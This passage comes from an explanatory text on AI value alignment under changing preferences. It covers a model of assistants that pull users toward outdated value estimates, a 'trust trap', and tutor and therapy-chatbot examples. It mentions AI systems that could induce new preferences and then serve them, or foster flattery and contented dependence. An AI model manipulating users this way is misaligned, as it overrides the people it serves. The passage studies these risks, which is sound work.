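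Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model what happens when assistants hold on to the past. An assistant keeps an estimate $M$ of its user's values $V$, and updates it at a rate $\lambda$:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

In each period the assistant pulls the user back toward that estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap. Meanwhile, experience moves her a fraction $w$ of the way toward the values that best fit her circumstances. Suppose that these best-fitting values move at a steady speed $v$. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the rules imply that she settles into trailing behind them by

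$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With $v$ at 0.01 and $w$ at 0.1, she trails by 0.1 without an assistant. With an assistant whose $\alpha$ is 0.2, she trails by 0.5 if it updates slowly, at a rate of 0.05, and by 0.14 if it updates quickly, at a rate of 0.5. The model also contains what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so they may keep relying on one that has fallen behind along with them.

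The model makes fast updating look like a safer remedy than it is, because the assistant in the model can only pull people toward values they recently held. A real assistant can also pull them toward new values. If it causes a change and quickly updates to match, it will then serve the preference it created.

Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a person whose values change should act on a weighted combination of her past, present and expected future values. The penalized objective in the earlier simulation of preference shifts was a similar compromise that gave equal weight to current, initial and naturally shifted preferences. With equal weights, westerns in the invented film study average 2.33 stars and rank below documentaries. If current preferences counted for two thirds and the others for a sixth each, westerns would average 2.57 and rank above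 documentaries. No measurement can show which of these weightings to use.

### A tutor and a therapy assistant

These standards are hardest to apply to systems meant to change people. Suppose Sam finds mathematics dull and would like to stop, but an AI tutor could get him to enjoy it. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie talks to a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought.

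| Standard | The tutor and Sam | The chatbot and Charlie |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | Lets Sam stop | Encourages the unhealthy thoughts |
| Later preferences | Favors good teaching, but also flattery that leaves Sam pleased with knowing little | Favors recovery, but also a contented dependence on the chatbot |
| Preferences without the system | Favors teaching only if Sam would have come around anyway | Favors treatment only if Charlie would have come to want it anyway |
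| Agreement of every reachable version | The bored Sam can block the lessons | The present Charlie can block the treatment |
| A fair process | Favors honest lessons that Sam can question and leave | Favors honest treatment that Charlie agreed to, if he was able to agree |

The earlier preferences look worse in this table than they need to, because people want more than one thing at a time. Sam may dislike the lessons and still want to pass his exam, and Charlie presumably opened a therapy app because he wanted to feel better. A designer who also learned those goals could justify much of what the tutor and the chatbot do by the users' initial preferences. This would not justify teaching a pupil who has no goal that mathematics serves but would be glad, years later, that someone had taught him.

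For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring influence against what a human tutor would do, rather than against no teaching. An AI tutor that changed Sam's interests about as much as a good teacher does would then stay within the limit. This works because societies already have a rough idea of how much teachers should influence pupils. They agree much less on how much a companion chatbot should influence a lonely adult.

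Therapy is a harder case for the process-based view, because the condition that brings someone to treatment can affect his ability to accept or refuse it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for problems like addiction, where leaving a person's preferences alone may harm him. Medicine has long faced this difficulty, and its rules on informed consent distinguish a patient's autonomous wishes from those caused by coercion or illness. A therapy chatbot could borrow part of that practice. Before starting, Charlie could tell a human clinician what he hopes will change and what he wants to keep, and the clinician, not the chatbot, could ask him about both a few months later.
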